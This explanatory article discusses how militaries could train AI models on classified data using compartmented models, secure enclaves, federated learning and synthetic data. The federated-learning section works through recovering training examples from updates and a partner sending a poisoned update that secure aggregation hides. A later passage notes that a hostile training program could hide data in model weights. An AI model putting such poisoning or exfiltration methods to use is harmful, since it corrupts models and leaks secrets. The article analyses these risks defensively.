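Suppose the Pentagon trains a model on 1,000 reports about missile sites and 50 about a spy at one of them. An analyst cleared to read only the missile site reports asks why officials believe a site is active. The model might answer that a technician there reported a delivery, which would expose the spy. A filter that searched for the spy's name or copied sentences would miss this answer.

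The Pentagon could train a separate model for each combination of compartments, but n compartments have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so ten compartments would require up to 1,023 models. Most of those combinations would have no users, but even a few dozen large models would be expensive. The Pentagon could instead train a single model and limit it to people cleared for all of its training data. That would be safer but would exclude many of the analysts the model was meant to help.

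The Decoder's account covers only who owns the data, which also leaves open who owns the trained copy of the model. The company has a commercial interest in the copy's parameters, while the Pentagon has a security interest in them because they have absorbed secrets from the data. If the company took the copy back to its own offices, it would take those secrets too.

### What has happened since March

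The steps reported between May and September 2026 involved using models on classified networks, not training them there. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Reuters does not say whether any of these companies will also train models on classified data.

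The Pentagon has also been removing Anthropic's models from its classified systems. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the removal was about 90 per cent complete by 10 September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He called relying on a single model a mistake.

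A similar break would be harder to manage if the company's model had been trained on classified documents. The Pentagon could keep the documents, but it could not transfer what the model had learned from them into a competitor's model. It would have to train the new model on the same documents and make sure nobody kept a copy of the old one.

An accredited centre also needs people and computers around it to prepare the data. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines the risk this creates at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which keep classified systems on closed networks but often prepare data and train models in less restricted ones. Each new partner or cloud connection gives hackers another way in. The Chinese group Silk Typhoon, for example, has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.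 The paper recommends that the laboratories keep their most sensitive data to themselves. The Pentagon plan could face the same risk if a contractor cleaned or labelled the reports somewhere less secure than the training centre.

### Secure enclaves

The owner of the data may not own the computers. UNIAN reported that Ukraine's archive runs on a cloud service outside the country. Ordinary encryption protects stored images from the cloud company, but a program has to decrypt them before training on them, and whoever controls the computer could read them then. A secure enclave built into the processor is meant to prevent this.

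Suppose an air force wants to train a classifier on 5,000 radar recordings in a commercial data centre. It first approves a training program and notes the program's hash. The processor loads the program into an enclave, a protected part of memory that it keeps encrypted, so the data centre's staff and other programs see only scrambled data. The processor then signs a statement that includes the hash of the loaded program, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Engineers call this remote attestation. If the hash matches, the air force sends the key that decrypts its recordings. The program decrypts them inside the enclave, trains the classifier and sends it out.

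The classifier still leaves the building, along with any messages the program produces. Some information can also escape by accident, because the data can affect how long a calculation takes, how much power it uses and which parts of memory it reads. Someone standing next to the machine may be able to measure these effects.

With an enclave, the air force no longer needs to trust everyone at the data centre, but it has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the program. Attestation would reveal that somebody had swapped the program for another, but it would not detect hostile code in the approved program, because the hash would still match.

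Ukrainian officials describe a secure perimeter around their data without explaining whether it includes this kind of hardware.

### Federated learning

Several owners may want to train one model together without pooling their data. In federated learning, each keeps its examples and a coordinator sends the model round. Every partner trains a copy on its own data and sends back the changes to the parameters. The coordinator averages the changes, updates the model and sends it out again, often for many rounds. In the simplest version, with K partners and Δ standing for the change that each proposes, the rule is

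new value = old value + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) ÷ K

This would suit the four units in the earlier example, each with ten images of a launcher under camouflage netting. They could train on all 40 images without exchanging any. A model with ten million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, so each unit would have to send four gigabytes over 100 rounds, which is easy between data centres but not over a jammed radio link.

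The examples stay at home, but the updates can reveal them. Take a tiny model that multiplies two measurements of a radar pulse by a weight each and adds a constant to get a score. If it trains on one pulse and its error is e, the usual method changes the two weights in proportion to 2e × x₁ and 2e × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the measurements. It changes the constant in proportion to 2e. Suppose the three changes are 1.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Anyone who sees them can calculate

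x₁ = 1.8 ÷ 0.4 = 4.5 and x₂ = 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5

and has recovered the pulse exactly. A real update combines many examples and passes through many layers, so recovery is much harder and often only approximate. The danger is greatest for a partner that has very few recordings.

Partners can hide their updates with a method called secure aggregation. Suppose one wants to send a change of 3 and another a change of 5. They secretly agree on a random number, say 40. The first adds it and sends 43, and the second subtracts it and sends −35. The coordinator adds these and gets 8, the correct total, but doesn't learn either partner's change.

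Secure aggregation also hides sabotage. Suppose three honest partners propose changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to one parameter. A fourth wants the average to be −1, so it sends −4.6. If the coordinator could see all four values, it could limit each to between −0.5 and 0.5, making the average 0.025, or use the median, 0.15. With secure aggregation, it sees only the total, −4. Cryptographic methods can prove that a hidden update is within a size limit, but not that it came from true examples.

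Even an update that the coordinator can read is hard to inspect, because it consists of millions of numbers and the coordinator isn't allowed to see the images behind them. A partner could follow the training procedure correctly on mislabelled images and send an update of ordinary size. In a coalition, a hacker inside one ally's network could do the same without any government being responsible.

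Rules that discard unusual updates also tend to discard what a model could learn from rare, valuable data. Suppose only one ally has recorded a radar's wartime mode. Training on its recordings changes some parameter by 2, while the other participants' updates are 0, 0 and 0.1. If the coordinator applies the median, 0.05, the model learns almost nothing about the mode, and the coordinator may suspect the ally of an attack.

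In federated learning, each partner has to trust every other partner's data and computers. It also has to trust the coordinator, unless secure aggregation hides the updates. All the partners receive the finished model and can test it for signs of one another's recordings.

### Synthetic data

An owner can also give a company artificial examples instead of real ones. Some come from a simulator, which calculates how radar waves would bounce off a computer model of a tank. Others come from a generator, a neural network that has learned from real images and produces new ones like them. The company can copy, inspect and share these examples freely, so this is the simplest of these methods to run. It is also the only one that doesn't require exposing the real examples to someone else's code.

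The artificial examples can still contain secrets. A generator may reproduce an image that it trained on. A simulator of an enemy's radar needs pulse values, which usually come from real recordings. The invented emitter library described earlier listed radar B with pulse intervals of 400 to 500 microseconds, although the radar could use intervals up to 900. If the owner simulated 1,000 pulses spread evenly over the listed range, the shortest and longest intervals would probably lie within a microsecond of 400 and 500. The country that built the radar could then tell from the simulated data that the library was missing the intervals above 500.

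The owner could also simulate intervals up to 900. This would hide the gap and might even teach the model to recognise settings that nobody had recorded, but it would carry the same risk of false alarms as widening B's range in the library.

Anyone who uses synthetic data has to trust the people who built the simulator or generator. Simulation rules out one kind of poisoning, because an enemy can't put inflatable launchers in front of a simulator. But one false assumption can affect every example. If the designers gave a tank the wrong coating, 10,000 simulated images would all contain the same error. A simulator also leaves out whatever its designers have not seen, such as the cages that Russian crews weld onto their tanks. Ukraine's supporters often argue that no simulation can replace its combat data. Ukraine stands to gain from this argument, but the cages suggest that the argument is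 at least partly right.

Testing the model on real data is the only way to find out how much the simulator got wrong. A company could train its model on synthetic images in its own offices and send it to the owner of the real data, who would test it on 40 secret photographs and return only the number it got right. That number has 41 possible values, so it carries less than six bits of information, whereas a hostile program could hide 80 million bits in a model trained on the photographs. The company could learn more by submitting many slightly different models, so the owner would have to limit the number of tests. The drawback of this approach is that the model never learns from a real image of its target.
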